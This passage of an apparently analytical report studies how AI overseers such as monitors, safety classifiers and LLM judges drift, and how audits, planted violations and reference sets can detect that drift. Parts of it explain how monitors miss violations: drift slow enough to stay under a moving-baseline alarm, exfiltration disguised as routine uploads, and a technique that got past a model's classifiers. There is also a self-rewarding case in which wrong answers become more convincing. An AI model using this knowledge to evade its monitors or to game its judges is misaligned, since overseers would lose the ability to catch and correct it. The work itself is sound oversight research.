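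Unlike an overseer at work, the model in this experiment saw all the sentences at once, so the share of violations never changed over time and the model had no record of past approvals. Temkit's histories are closer to a sequence, because a run of mostly "yes" verdicts is also a run in which violations are rare. Temkit's published formula implies that judges were stricter after such a run than after an evenly split one, which would make them similar to the people in Levari and colleagues' experiments. But Temkit concludes that the judges were more lenient, which would make them similar to the luggage searchers.

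### A matched test for an overseer

None of these AI experiments varied how quickly violations worsened, or how rare they were, in a sequence of requests to a permission reviewer. An experimenter could do both with a design close to the penny jar, and avoid its main flaw by comparing four histories:

| Requests before the test item | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Each slightly riskier than the last | The gradual rise |
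| The same requests in random order | Equal exposure without a gradual rise |
| Acceptable requests only | A sudden jump when the test item arrives |
| None | The overseer's starting standard |

All four conditions would use the same test items, a mix of violations and acceptable requests labeled in advance by people who hadn't seen the histories. If the overseer approved more violations after the gradual rise than after the shuffled version, the small steps themselves would be responsible. If approval rates rose equally after both, that would point to exposure.

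When a person judges one test item, that judgment can affect how they judge the next. An experimenter can avoid this with an AI overseer by copying its context after a long history and giving each copy a different test item.

A strict overseer will refuse some of the escalating requests, so its context will contain refusals as well as approvals. Filling in approvals for it would keep the histories the same, but Khullar and colleagues found that models rate their own output differently from text that someone else supplied. Running the test both with the overseer's own verdicts and with supplied approvals would show whether this difference matters.

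To test the effect of rarity, the experimenter could give the overseer histories of 200 requests in which 100, 10 or 1 are equally serious violations. Each history should come in three versions: one with no feedback, one with the correct answer after each verdict, and one with only the outcome of each approved action. The third version would be the most informative about normalization of deviance, because comparing it with the first would show whether harmless outcomes make the overseer more lenient.

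In such a study, a single shift of three percentage points would mean little, because Kaplan found that two runs of the same model on the same 180 questions about taking resources typically differed by about that much. Kaplan also found that similar questions tend to get similar answers, which multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three. An experimenter would need about 700 violations per condition to detect a fall from 90 to 85 percent in the share the overseer catches, but could need about 2,100 if many of the test items were variations on one another. The experimenter should run the overseer with reasoning on and off, and count the cases where it gives no verdict separately from the approvals.

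## Overseers retrained or adjusted on their own past decisions

If an overseer's earlier verdicts shift its standard within one context, the shift ends with the session. But if a developer trains the overseer on its past verdicts, or a team rewrites its rules after a month of alerts, later verdicts start from the new standard, as they did at NASA.

### A monitor trained on its own log

Suppose a company's monitor reads everything its coding agents do. Staff investigate the actions it flags and record whether each one was a violation. Nobody investigates the rest, so the log lists them as acceptable. After a few months, the company trains a new monitor to reproduce the judgments in the log.

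Researchers call this one-sided feedback, or selective labels, because the learner finds out the truth about only one kind of decision. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) gives the older name "apple tasting" (a taster learns nothing about the apples left in the crate) and notes that a learner in this position may be unable to observe its own losses. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how human reviewers at frontier AI companies already examine the activity that monitors flag. It does not cover how companies train monitors, so the training step in this example is hypothetical.

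Let the monitor catch 95 percent of type A violations, such as deleting shared data, and 40 percent of type B, such as sending private data out in what looks like a routine upload. Assume that the new monitor can tell the two types apart, and that every action that looks like either type is a violation. With 1,000 violations of each type, the log and the new monitor look like this:

| | Type A | Type B |
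|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and logged as violations | 950 | 400 |
| Missed, and logged as acceptable | 50 | 600 |
| Chance of a violation, as the new monitor learns it | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Result with a cutoff of 0.5 | Flags all | Passes all |

The new monitor is stricter than the old one on type A, so a test that used only type A would show an improvement. But across both types, it catches 50 percent of violations, down from the old monitor's 67.5 percent.

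The company would have trouble noticing, because the log records only the violations that the monitor flagged, so a detection rate calculated from it is always 100 percent. The new monitor's log contains no type B violations. At that point, lowering the cutoff to 0.3 would still catch them, but after a second retraining on the newest log alone, the learned chance would be zero and no cutoff would help.

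This loop resembles normalization of deviance more than any of the context effects do, because an approval that causes no visible trouble becomes training data for the next approval. It meets the conditions on change, direction and cause, but it is less clear that the drift builds up. In this simple model, all the drift happens in one retraining. After that, the monitor always flags the types it used to catch more than half the time and never flags the others. A real classifier generalizes, so if it stopped flagging type B, it could also catch less of a similar type that the old monitor caught 60 percent of the time. The drift could also continue if agents learned which actions pass and took them more often.

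The evidence that retraining a model on its own past decisions can go wrong is mostly mathematical. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove it using the example of a lender that sees repayment data only for the applicants it approves. Every applicant would repay, but the lender's model initially favors a trait that one in ten has. The lender approves only those applicants, they repay, and retraining on their data gives the trait the largest weight the model's settings allow. With repayment data on everyone, the model would have given the trait no weight. The two models are as far apart as any two permitted models can be, even though the applicants never changed.

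Their remedy is to keep the unlabeled cases in the training data, put upper and lower limits on the probability of each missing outcome, and train against the worst case within those limits. In a simulated lending market, the results came close to those from retraining with complete data.

The direction of the drift depends on which decisions nobody checks. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) examines fraud detection where a company never verifies the transactions it flags but eventually learns whether the ones it lets through were fraudulent. False alarms then enter the training data as fraud, which would tend to make the next model stricter. A permission reviewer such as Codex's could lack feedback on both its denials and its approvals. An action it denies never runs, so nobody finds out whether it was harmless, and an action it approves can do damage that nobody reports.

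### Random audits

Staff can fill the gap by also investigating a random share r of the actions that the monitor did not flag. The log then marks 40 percent of type B violations correctly because the monitor flagged them, plus a share r of the other 60 percent. Violations become the majority label for type B when

0.40 + 0.60r > 0.5, or r > 1/6 ≈ 17%

Few companies could afford to investigate a sixth of everything their agents do, and delay raises the required audit rate, r. Once a new monitor passes all of type B, audits are the only source of correct labels, and r would have to exceed 50 percent.

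Weighting removes this requirement. The company drops the unaudited actions from the training data and counts each audited one 1/r times to represent the ones nobody checked. At an audit rate of 1 percent, staff find about 6 of the 600 missed violations, and each counts as 100. Type B then appears in the training data about as often as it occurs, always labeled a violation. Acceptable actions need the weights too, because most of them are unflagged. Dropping the unaudited ones without weighting the rest would make acceptable behavior look rare and produce a monitor that flags too much.

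Weighting makes the estimate correct on average, but a single audit's estimate can still be far off. With six expected finds, the weighted count of 600 has a standard deviation of about 240. Violations are also usually much rarer than in this example. If one unflagged action in 1,000 is a violation, more than a third of random audits of 1,000 unflagged actions will find none. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with data labeled by AI, warns that checking only flagged records misses the errors that matter for its purposes, and recommends reading a random, weighted sample of the rest. In one of its tests, a pilot of 400 records found four misses, too few to support a conclusion.

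Audits can be random but weighted toward suspicious cases. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that learns how strongly two characteristics of a claim predict fraud. Both true weights were 1. When the insurer always investigated the most suspicious claim, it picked only claims with both characteristics at their maximum. Such claims reveal only the sum of the weights, so any two weights adding up to 2 fitted the data equally well, and after 1,000 investigations the estimates had settled on wrong values. When the insurer instead drew claims at random in proportion to their suspicion, the estimates converged on the right values. A company could audit its agents' actions in the same way, which would concentrate the work on doubtful cases without ignoring the rest. The result comes from simulation, and Revelas and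 colleagues have not proved that their method always works.

Companies can also plant violations, so that they know the correct verdict in advance. According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI criticizes Anthropic's published results for reporting how often monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts reach a human reviewer, since later filters can discard them. Planted violations also cover only the kinds of misbehavior someone thought of. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight monitor on 153,581 examples and found that it improved largely on misbehavior similar to the training data. Training a monitor on many examples of one kind of violation would therefore not reliably teach it to recognize another.

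### A guardrail that learns from outside reports

Since April 2026, the security company Sangfor has retrained a safety classifier on the classifier's own mistakes without relying on it to find them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier, a small model that screens what users ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Customers report harmful requests that got through, and Sangfor's security staff collect new attacks from tests, papers and forums. AI agents then write about 4,000 examples of the new threat and of similar but harmless requests. The training set keeps every example that the current classifier labels wrongly or with low confidence, along with some of the easy ones. Sangfor trains each version from the original base model on the data from all rounds, so the weights from a bad round don't carry over.

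Over six rounds, the guardrail learned six new threats. From the first version to the last, its F1 scores on six general safety benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points (out of 100). F1 combines misses with false alarms, so it could hide a small shift from one to the other, but there is no sign that the guardrail's standard loosened with each retraining.

Ming and colleagues compared this system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains only when its own detector finds a request unusual. Two new kinds of misinformation read like ordinary text, so the detector never flagged them and AdaptiveGuard never learned to catch them. On false claims about territorial sovereignty, it scored 18.8, against 99.1 for Sangfor's latest version. AdaptiveGuard did not become more lenient, but it kept missing this misinformation for the same reason that type B disappears in the example, which is that it retrained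 only on what it had flagged itself. Sangfor ran this comparison on threats from its own traffic, which probably favored its product.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes another way to find misses, in which a second model estimates whether a safety classifier's verdict on each item is correct. In the best case, the second model caught 81 percent of the unsafe items that a classifier had passed. When the researchers introduced ten kinds of harm that they had held out from the setup, all ten led mainly to misses rather than false alarms. New threats may therefore tend to produce misses, which one-sided feedback leaves unchecked.

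### A baseline that follows the drift

Sangfor also searches for threats that nobody has named yet by measuring how far each conversation is from the guardrail's training data. It recalculates the cutoff for "novel" with every version, so a category the guardrail has learned no longer counts as new. The recalculation is fairly safe because people confirm each new threat before it shapes the training data. Other detectors automatically update their baseline for normal behavior from whatever data comes in.

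Take a monitor that tracks some measure of an agent's behavior, such as how much data it sends to outside servers. The monitor compares each reading x with a baseline b and raises an alarm if the gap between them exceeds a threshold T. After each reading, it moves the baseline a fraction α of the way toward what it has just observed:

b(next) = b + α(x − b)

Now let the behavior worsen steadily by d at every step. The gap g grows by d because the behavior has moved, and shrinks by αg because the baseline has followed:

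g(next) = (1 − α)g + d

The gap stops growing when these two effects cancel, that is, when αg = d. It settles at

g = d ÷ α

The alarm therefore never sounds if d ÷ α stays below T, which means that the monitor accepts any drift slower than αT per step, however far it eventually goes. With α = 0.1 and a threshold of 3, the limit is 0.3 per step:

| Drift per step | Gap settles at | Alarm with the moving baseline | Alarm with a fixed baseline |
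|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Never | Step 31 |
| 0.2 | 2 | Never | Step 16 |
| 0.4 | 4 | Step 14 | Step 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | Step 9 | Step 7 |

At a drift of 0.2 per step, the agent's behavior has moved by 20 after 100 steps, nearly seven times the threshold, but the monitor still measures a gap of 2. A sudden jump of 4 would set off the alarm. NASA's reviews had a similar weakness because they compared new damage with damage already accepted.

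This calculation leaves out noise, which can help expose a drift. If readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1, a settled gap of 2 would set off the alarm on about 16 percent of steps, compared with 0.2 percent when nothing is drifting. An operator would notice the change by tracking how often the alarm sounded, but would miss it by dismissing each brief alarm as a fluke.

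With a slower baseline, the monitor misses fewer slow drifts but takes longer to adjust to legitimate change. With α = 0.01, it would miss only drifts below 0.03 per step. But if a new project permanently raised the readings by 5, the alarm would sound for 51 steps in a row instead of 5. A better solution is to add a second baseline that stays fixed until a person decides to reset it.

A detector with a fixed baseline can also miss slow drift. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied four simulated walking robots whose velocity readings gradually drifted from the true values. A separate model predicted each robot's next readings, and detectors compared its errors with those from 300 clean steps at the start. Hong tested 16 drift rates, with 80 runs of 1,000 steps for each combination of robot, detector and rate. As the rate rose, the share of runs in which the detector caught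 the drift jumped from almost 0 to almost 100 percent. The jump came at a rate between 0.0001 and 0.012 per step, depending on the robot and the detector, and making the prediction model larger did not change that rate.

These turning points don't follow from the formula, because Hong's baseline stayed fixed once the drift began. They probably also reflect the length of the runs, since a drift that a detector missed in the remaining 700 steps might have become obvious in 7,000. One of the robots, a one-legged hopper, often fell before any detector reacted. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average, and no detector fired. But the hopper was already unstable, and even with almost no drift it fell in about half of the runs.

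Hong also found that no detector noticed errors that swung back and forth, and calls this a basic limit of such monitoring. But the comparison with steady drift is uneven, because at a setting of 0.01 the drift reaches 7 by the end of a run, while the swinging error never exceeds 0.01. The study is useful evidence that gradual change can escape a detector that would catch sudden change, but it involved no language models and no judgments about rules.

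### Critics that apply written principles

Developers also train new models on overseers' verdicts. For example, a constitutional critic receives a question, two answers and one of its written principles, such as a preference for the less harmful answer, and picks the answer that better satisfies the principle. The next model learns to produce the kind of answer the critic prefers.

The constitution's principles stay the same, but how the critic interprets a word like "harmful" depends on its weights. The standard it applies stays fixed if the developer freezes those weights, but can change if each newly trained model becomes the next critic.

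Self-rewarding training goes further by using one model to both write and judge answers. It grew out of constitutional AI and a 2024 proposal for self-rewarding language models. In each round, the model writes several answers to a question and scores them, and the developer trains it to prefer the ones it scored highly. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study, describes a simple version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. Each round of this version makes the model more likely to give answers it already favored, without using any information about whether they are right.

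### Scores that rise without better answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the model Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without ever seeing the correct ones, and train on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou prevented the model from reasoning at length so that it would make many mistakes. After two rounds, the model approved 93.8 percent of its answers, up from 71.6 percent, while its accuracy went from 20.9 percent to 20.2 percent.

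Training had made the wrong answers more convincing, so the judge had not necessarily become more lenient. When Zhou gave the new answers to a frozen copy of the original judge, its approval of wrong answers rose from 65 to 89 percent on a sample of 128 questions. Judges that had played no part in the training also approved wrong answers more often. Gemma-3-12B's approval rate rose from 76 to 92 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48 to 57 percent.

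Signal detection theory supports this reading. The model's rate of rejecting correct answers stayed at about 3.5 percent while its rate of rejecting wrong ones fell from 35 to 9 percent, so its discrimination (d′) dropped from about 1.4 to 0.5. The criterion c rose from about 1.1 to 1.6, but only because c is the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between correct and wrong answers, which had moved. An operator who calculated c alone could mistake better-disguised violations for a looser standard.

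To check that the judge's rewards had caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with rewards for matching the correct answer. The inflation disappeared, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because those are the only answers a judge can wrongly approve. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was 84 percent before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. Newer models solve such problems easily, so the result matters most for tasks near the limit of a model's abilities. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both author and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five training runs.

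Even a panel of three models from different companies, all of which had to agree, accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers in the most favorable run. Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before using the one under review worked much better. On the sample of 128 questions, Qwen3-4B approved 1.2 percent of wrong answers this way, compared with 71.9 percent when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem itself and compare the answers exactly. A permission reviewer has no single correct answer to compute, though it could write down what the user has authorized before reading the agent's request.

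A frozen judge can also remain reliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used answers from four models to adjust a judge so that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. It then froze the judge and used it to train a fifth model. Over 25,600 answers per run, the judge's scores never drifted above the true rate of correct answers and were, if anything, slightly too cautious.

The headline score may barely change even when answers get much worse. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an evaluation of two models trained to write code and found that 63 to 67 percent of their answers were invalid Python, up from less than 1 percent. For the model that had trained on an AI judge's rewards, the score from a strong AI judge fell only from 96.7 to 94.0 percent. That score counted a problem as solved if the judge approved at least one of 32 attempts.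 The judge approved 61 percent of this model's invalid answers, a weakness that had hardly mattered while such answers were rare.

Fetanat could not find the cause and does not attribute the problem to the training. A fault in loading the saved models could have damaged their output. The case is still relevant because a quick syntax check exposed damage that a team watching only the judge's score would have missed.

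None of these experiments shows a judge's own standard loosening because it trained on its past approvals. To test for that, a developer would have the judge from each round score the same set of correct and incorrect answers.

### When people retune a monitor

People make most changes to deployed overseers, usually in response to particular mistakes. They can raise the score that triggers an alert, rewrite the instructions, or retrain the model on corrected examples. In the production system that *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes, developers and security analysts regularly review misclassified conversations. They may expand the list of what the guardrail allows if it has blocked legitimate requests, or the list of what it blocks if a new kind of attack has got through.

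Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that deliberately blocked many harmless requests, which the company calls a safety margin. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

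In August, Anthropic loosened its biology classifier, which had blocked almost all questions on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised text. The system then diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a less capable model.

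There are good reasons to regard the change as a correction. Anthropic had said at launch that it would block some harmless requests at first and improve the safeguards later, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the plan to loosen them was not a response to weeks without incidents. The company also checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But it published no detection rate from before or after the change, and a large fall in false alarms can come from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, from setting a more lenient threshold, or both.

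An invented example shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose the old classifier caught 99 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly blocked 20 percent of harmless ones. An 85 percent cut would bring its false alarms down to 3 percent. If d′ stayed the same, detection would fall to about 90 percent, and ten times as many dangerous requests would get through. To keep catching 99 percent, the new classifier would need a d′ of about 4.2 instead of 3.2. Anthropic describes its classifier as better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would mean a higher d′, but outsiders can't tell how much of the 85 percent cut is due to this.

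Sangfor's figures for role-play, one of its new threats, show a clear correction. The first version of its guardrail blocked 66.9 percent of harmless role-play requests and 97.4 percent of harmful ones. After retraining to address role-play, it blocked 1.7 percent of the harmless requests and 97.7 percent of the harmful ones. The criterion for blocking rose from about −1.2 to 0.1, but d′, which measures how well the guardrail distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, also rose, from 1.5 to 4.1. The guardrail therefore accepted far more harmless requests without missing more attacks.

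The monitor's standards are likely to erode when the team hears about only one kind of mistake. A user whose harmless request gets blocked will complain the same day, but a missed violation may never be discovered. This is the same one-sided feedback as before, except that people, rather than a training algorithm, adjust the monitor. The team could respond sensibly to every complaint and still loosen the monitor a little each time.

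Small steps can then add up. Imagine a monitor that catches 95 percent of violations and flags 10 percent of acceptable actions. Every quarter, the team halves the false alarms by raising the alert threshold, and the monitor's d′ stays at about 2.9:

| Quarter | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Violations missed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 95% | 5 |
| First | 5% | 90% | 10 |
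| Second | 2.5% | 83% | 17 |
| Third | 1.25% | 75% | 25 |

Each change lowers detection by only five to eight points, which a team might reasonably accept in exchange for half as many false alarms. But the monitor now misses five times as many violations as it did at launch. Accepting that would be justified learning if, for example, the team had found that the violations do less damage than it feared. If its only reason is that nobody has reported any harm, it is repeating Mulloy's argument from 24 successful flights.

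Justifying each change with an analysis isn't enough to prevent this, since NASA had an analysis for its erosion limit too. A team can protect itself better by setting aside a collection of known violations at launch, adding to it whenever an audit finds a new kind, and deciding in advance how many the monitor may miss. Before each change, the team would run the proposed version on that collection and compare its results with those of both the launch version and the current one.

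## Replacing the judge while keeping the standard

Even if a company keeps its overseer's rules and threshold the same, the standard can change when it replaces the model that applies them. Companies replace models often. OpenAI's dated snapshots of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for example, are seven weeks apart. Staff turnover has a similar but slower effect on human teams. When one reviewer in ten leaves, the other nine still apply the old standard and can teach it to the newcomer, whereas a new model takes over every verdict on the same day.

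Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured five such replacements by having the old and new models grade the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000:

| Replacement | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

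Two of the new models were more lenient and three were stricter. The largest change was 13 percent of the scale. On a separate set of English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent of the range. A company that used all three Sonnet versions in turn would first have become 45 points more lenient, then ended up 88 points stricter than when it started.

These shifts are not normalization of deviance, because past approvals did not cause them. An operator could still mistake them for it, and a stricter replacement judge could hide drift that was already under way.

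### Origin, order and resolution

An average can't show what kind of change has occurred. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, collected 14,882 judge calls, mostly on machine-learning research proposals, from old and new versions of several models. They describe the score that a judge gives to an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

z(x) is the judge's assessment of each quality, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each quality counts, b raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and g converts the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change any of these.

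Suppose a judge scores five proposals and accepts those with at least 6 points. These invented scores show the effect of changing one part at a time:

| Proposal | Old judge | Origin moved (b) | Order changed (w) | Resolution lost (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

When the origin moves, every score rises by one and the company accepts B. Raising the cutoff to 7 restores the old decisions, so the company only needs to recalibrate. When the order changes, the average is still 6, but A now scores higher than D. No cutoff lets the company accept D and reject A, so it has to score everything again with the new judge or keep the old one. When the new judge loses resolution, all five proposals get the same score. Any cutoff would then let the company accept only all of them or none, so it should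 withhold the scores.

In signal detection terms, shifting the origin of the scale while keeping the cutoff fixed changes the criterion. Losing resolution lowers discrimination, and ranking cases in a different order can raise or lower it.

Zhang and Yang found a real case resembling each. Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did, and it was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals alike.

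Gemma 4 was on average 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, a difference not distinguishable from zero. But it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Of the six open-weight judges, it also ranked proposals most closely in line with human reviewers' ratings of soundness. Restoring Gemma 3's decisions would therefore have brought back some of its mistakes. A company that wants to keep its written standard, rather than the old judge's reading of it, needs items labeled by people.

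Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific rationale for each one, and its lists of defects distinguished sound from flawed proposals better than its predecessor's did, so an operator who read only the explanations would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the instructions restored some of the variation in scores. The judge did not have this problem on code reviews, so a judge that works on one task may fail on another.

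To test whether the gap arose because newer judges have more background knowledge, Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same facts about each proposal. The gap shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data ruled out an effect of more than about 0.14. But those facts covered few of the proposals' known defects, so information from an expert might have had more effect.

### A test before the switch

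Zhang and Yang propose having both versions score a small frozen set before the new one takes over. Theirs contained 48 proposals: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary ones. The test takes about 200 calls and checks for the most serious failure first:

| Check | Sign of trouble | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold the new judge |
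| Order | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version agrees with its own repeat | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Origin | Accept-or-reject decisions differ on more than 10% of items | Recalibrate |

They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried the first and last checks unchanged on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's pro model was 0.42 more lenient than its flash model. The rule recommended recalibration for both pairs. On 220 further proposals, the two GPT versions made different decisions 33 percent of the time without recalibration and 19 percent with it.

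The researchers did not apply the check on order in these trials, and it may be too sensitive. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, the GPT versions agreed with each other at 0.85 and with their own repeats at 0.89 and 0.92. Applied literally, the rule would have required scoring everything again, as it would have for Qwen, the researchers' example of a change mainly in origin. A company using the check would have to decide how much reordering to accept.

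Keeping the old judge isn't always possible either. Partway through the study, Sunkavalli could no longer use Claude Sonnet 4 because its provider had restricted access to older models.

### Better judges and bigger juries

An upgrade may not even make a judge more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four datasets:

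| Dataset | Accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B | Accuracy of Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar: 419 pairs of answers, designed to mislead judges | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM: 894 pairs | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena: 1,997 pairs | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict: 200 single answers | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On the datasets of pairs, no MiniMax release differed reliably from the one before, and the differences never exceeded 2.2 percentage points. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same standard, because two judges can be right equally often and make different mistakes.

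A company might try to depend less on any one version by taking the majority verdict of several judges, or of several samples from one judge. This helps only to the extent that the votes contain different errors. If the errors of K votes have an average correlation ρ, the votes are worth about

n = K ÷ [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For repeated samples from the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, Yang and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes are worth barely more than one. For MiniMax, with ρ around 0.7, five are worth about 1.3.

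Their main example is Qwen3 1.7B, whose accuracy rose only from 46.3 percent with one vote to 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five. It is an awkward example because this judge was wrong more often than right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43 percent. The predictions for all their juries of repeated samples are better evidence. When the researchers assumed independent votes, their accuracy predictions were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. Allowing for correlation reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4.

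Mixing different models helps more, but less than you would expect from the number of judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with the less than one expected if their errors were independent. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.39). In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that their standard is sound.

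### Reference items and planted violations

An operator can detect drift more directly by having the overseer judge items whose correct verdicts people have already settled. If the items and their labels stay fixed, a lasting change in the verdicts has to come from the overseer. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used such a set to tell a change in the judge from a decline in the product being graded. The test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 reference items, and one recheck for every five live items, Li's method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and a quarter as many rechecks, it detected the change in only 7 percent of runs. An alarm that responds only to falling scores would have missed the change, because a more lenient judge raises scores.

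Frequent checking also requires a statistical test designed for repeated use. When Li repeated an ordinary 5 percent significance test after every observation, it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs where nothing had changed. Li's own method keeps the chance of a false alarm below 10 percent however often an operator checks the results.

Where the operator places the items determines which causes of drift they can reveal:

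| Cause of drift | Reference items in a fresh context | Violations planted in live sessions |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Verdicts change | Verdicts change |
| Revised rules or threshold | Verdicts change | Verdicts change |
| Earlier decisions in the context | Verdicts stay the same | Verdicts change |

Rerunning the fixed items under the old rules separates the first two causes. For the last, the operator can add the violation to a copy of a live session, so the violation is never carried out and doesn't enter the real session's history.

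### Fictional bombs at airports

Many airports already plant violations to test their staff. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose detection rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent better odds of finding the real item. As long as the images remained hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7,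 meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners.

Planted threats can also reveal drift during a shift. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss aviation security research center CASRA, describes a study that found screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

The method has weaknesses that an AI version could share. Screeners found only 79 percent of the real items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. Some planted images are easy to spot because they look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that the threat aligned badly with the rest of the bag in about one image in six. They estimated that the miss rate would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 percent without this flaw, so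 it explains only a small part of the gap between the two detection rates.

Collecting the results is also useless if nobody examines them. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that American airports' data were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had not analyzed them nationally. The TSA later did so and concluded that the method kept screeners vigilant but did little to help design their training.

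### How many planted items are enough

Suppose an operator wants to notice a fall in detection from 90 to 80 percent. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall, the number of planted violations needed in each period is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 196

The factor 7.85 comes from those two chosen probabilities. The operator therefore needs about 200 planted violations before the suspected change and 200 after it. At the 2.9 percent planting rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, each set of 200 would take about 6,900 reviews. At the review rate in OpenAI's snapshot of Auto-review, Codex would take roughly 96,000 actions to generate that many reviews.

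Testing both versions on the same violations reduces the number of items needed, and a model in a fresh context won't remember them as a human screener might. If the new version misses a tenth of the items and otherwise matches the old one, about 80 items are enough. If it misses 12 percent that the old version caught but catches 2 percent that the old one missed, the operator needs about 110. Numerical scores carry more information than flag-or-pass decisions, which helps explain why 20 reference essays were enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five shifts. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100.

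The set should also contain acceptable items, because a fall in detection alone doesn't show whether an overseer has become more lenient or worse at telling acceptable items from unacceptable ones. Threat image projection gave no usable false-alarm rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, so a screener who reported every bag would have had a perfect score.

### Limits of a reference set

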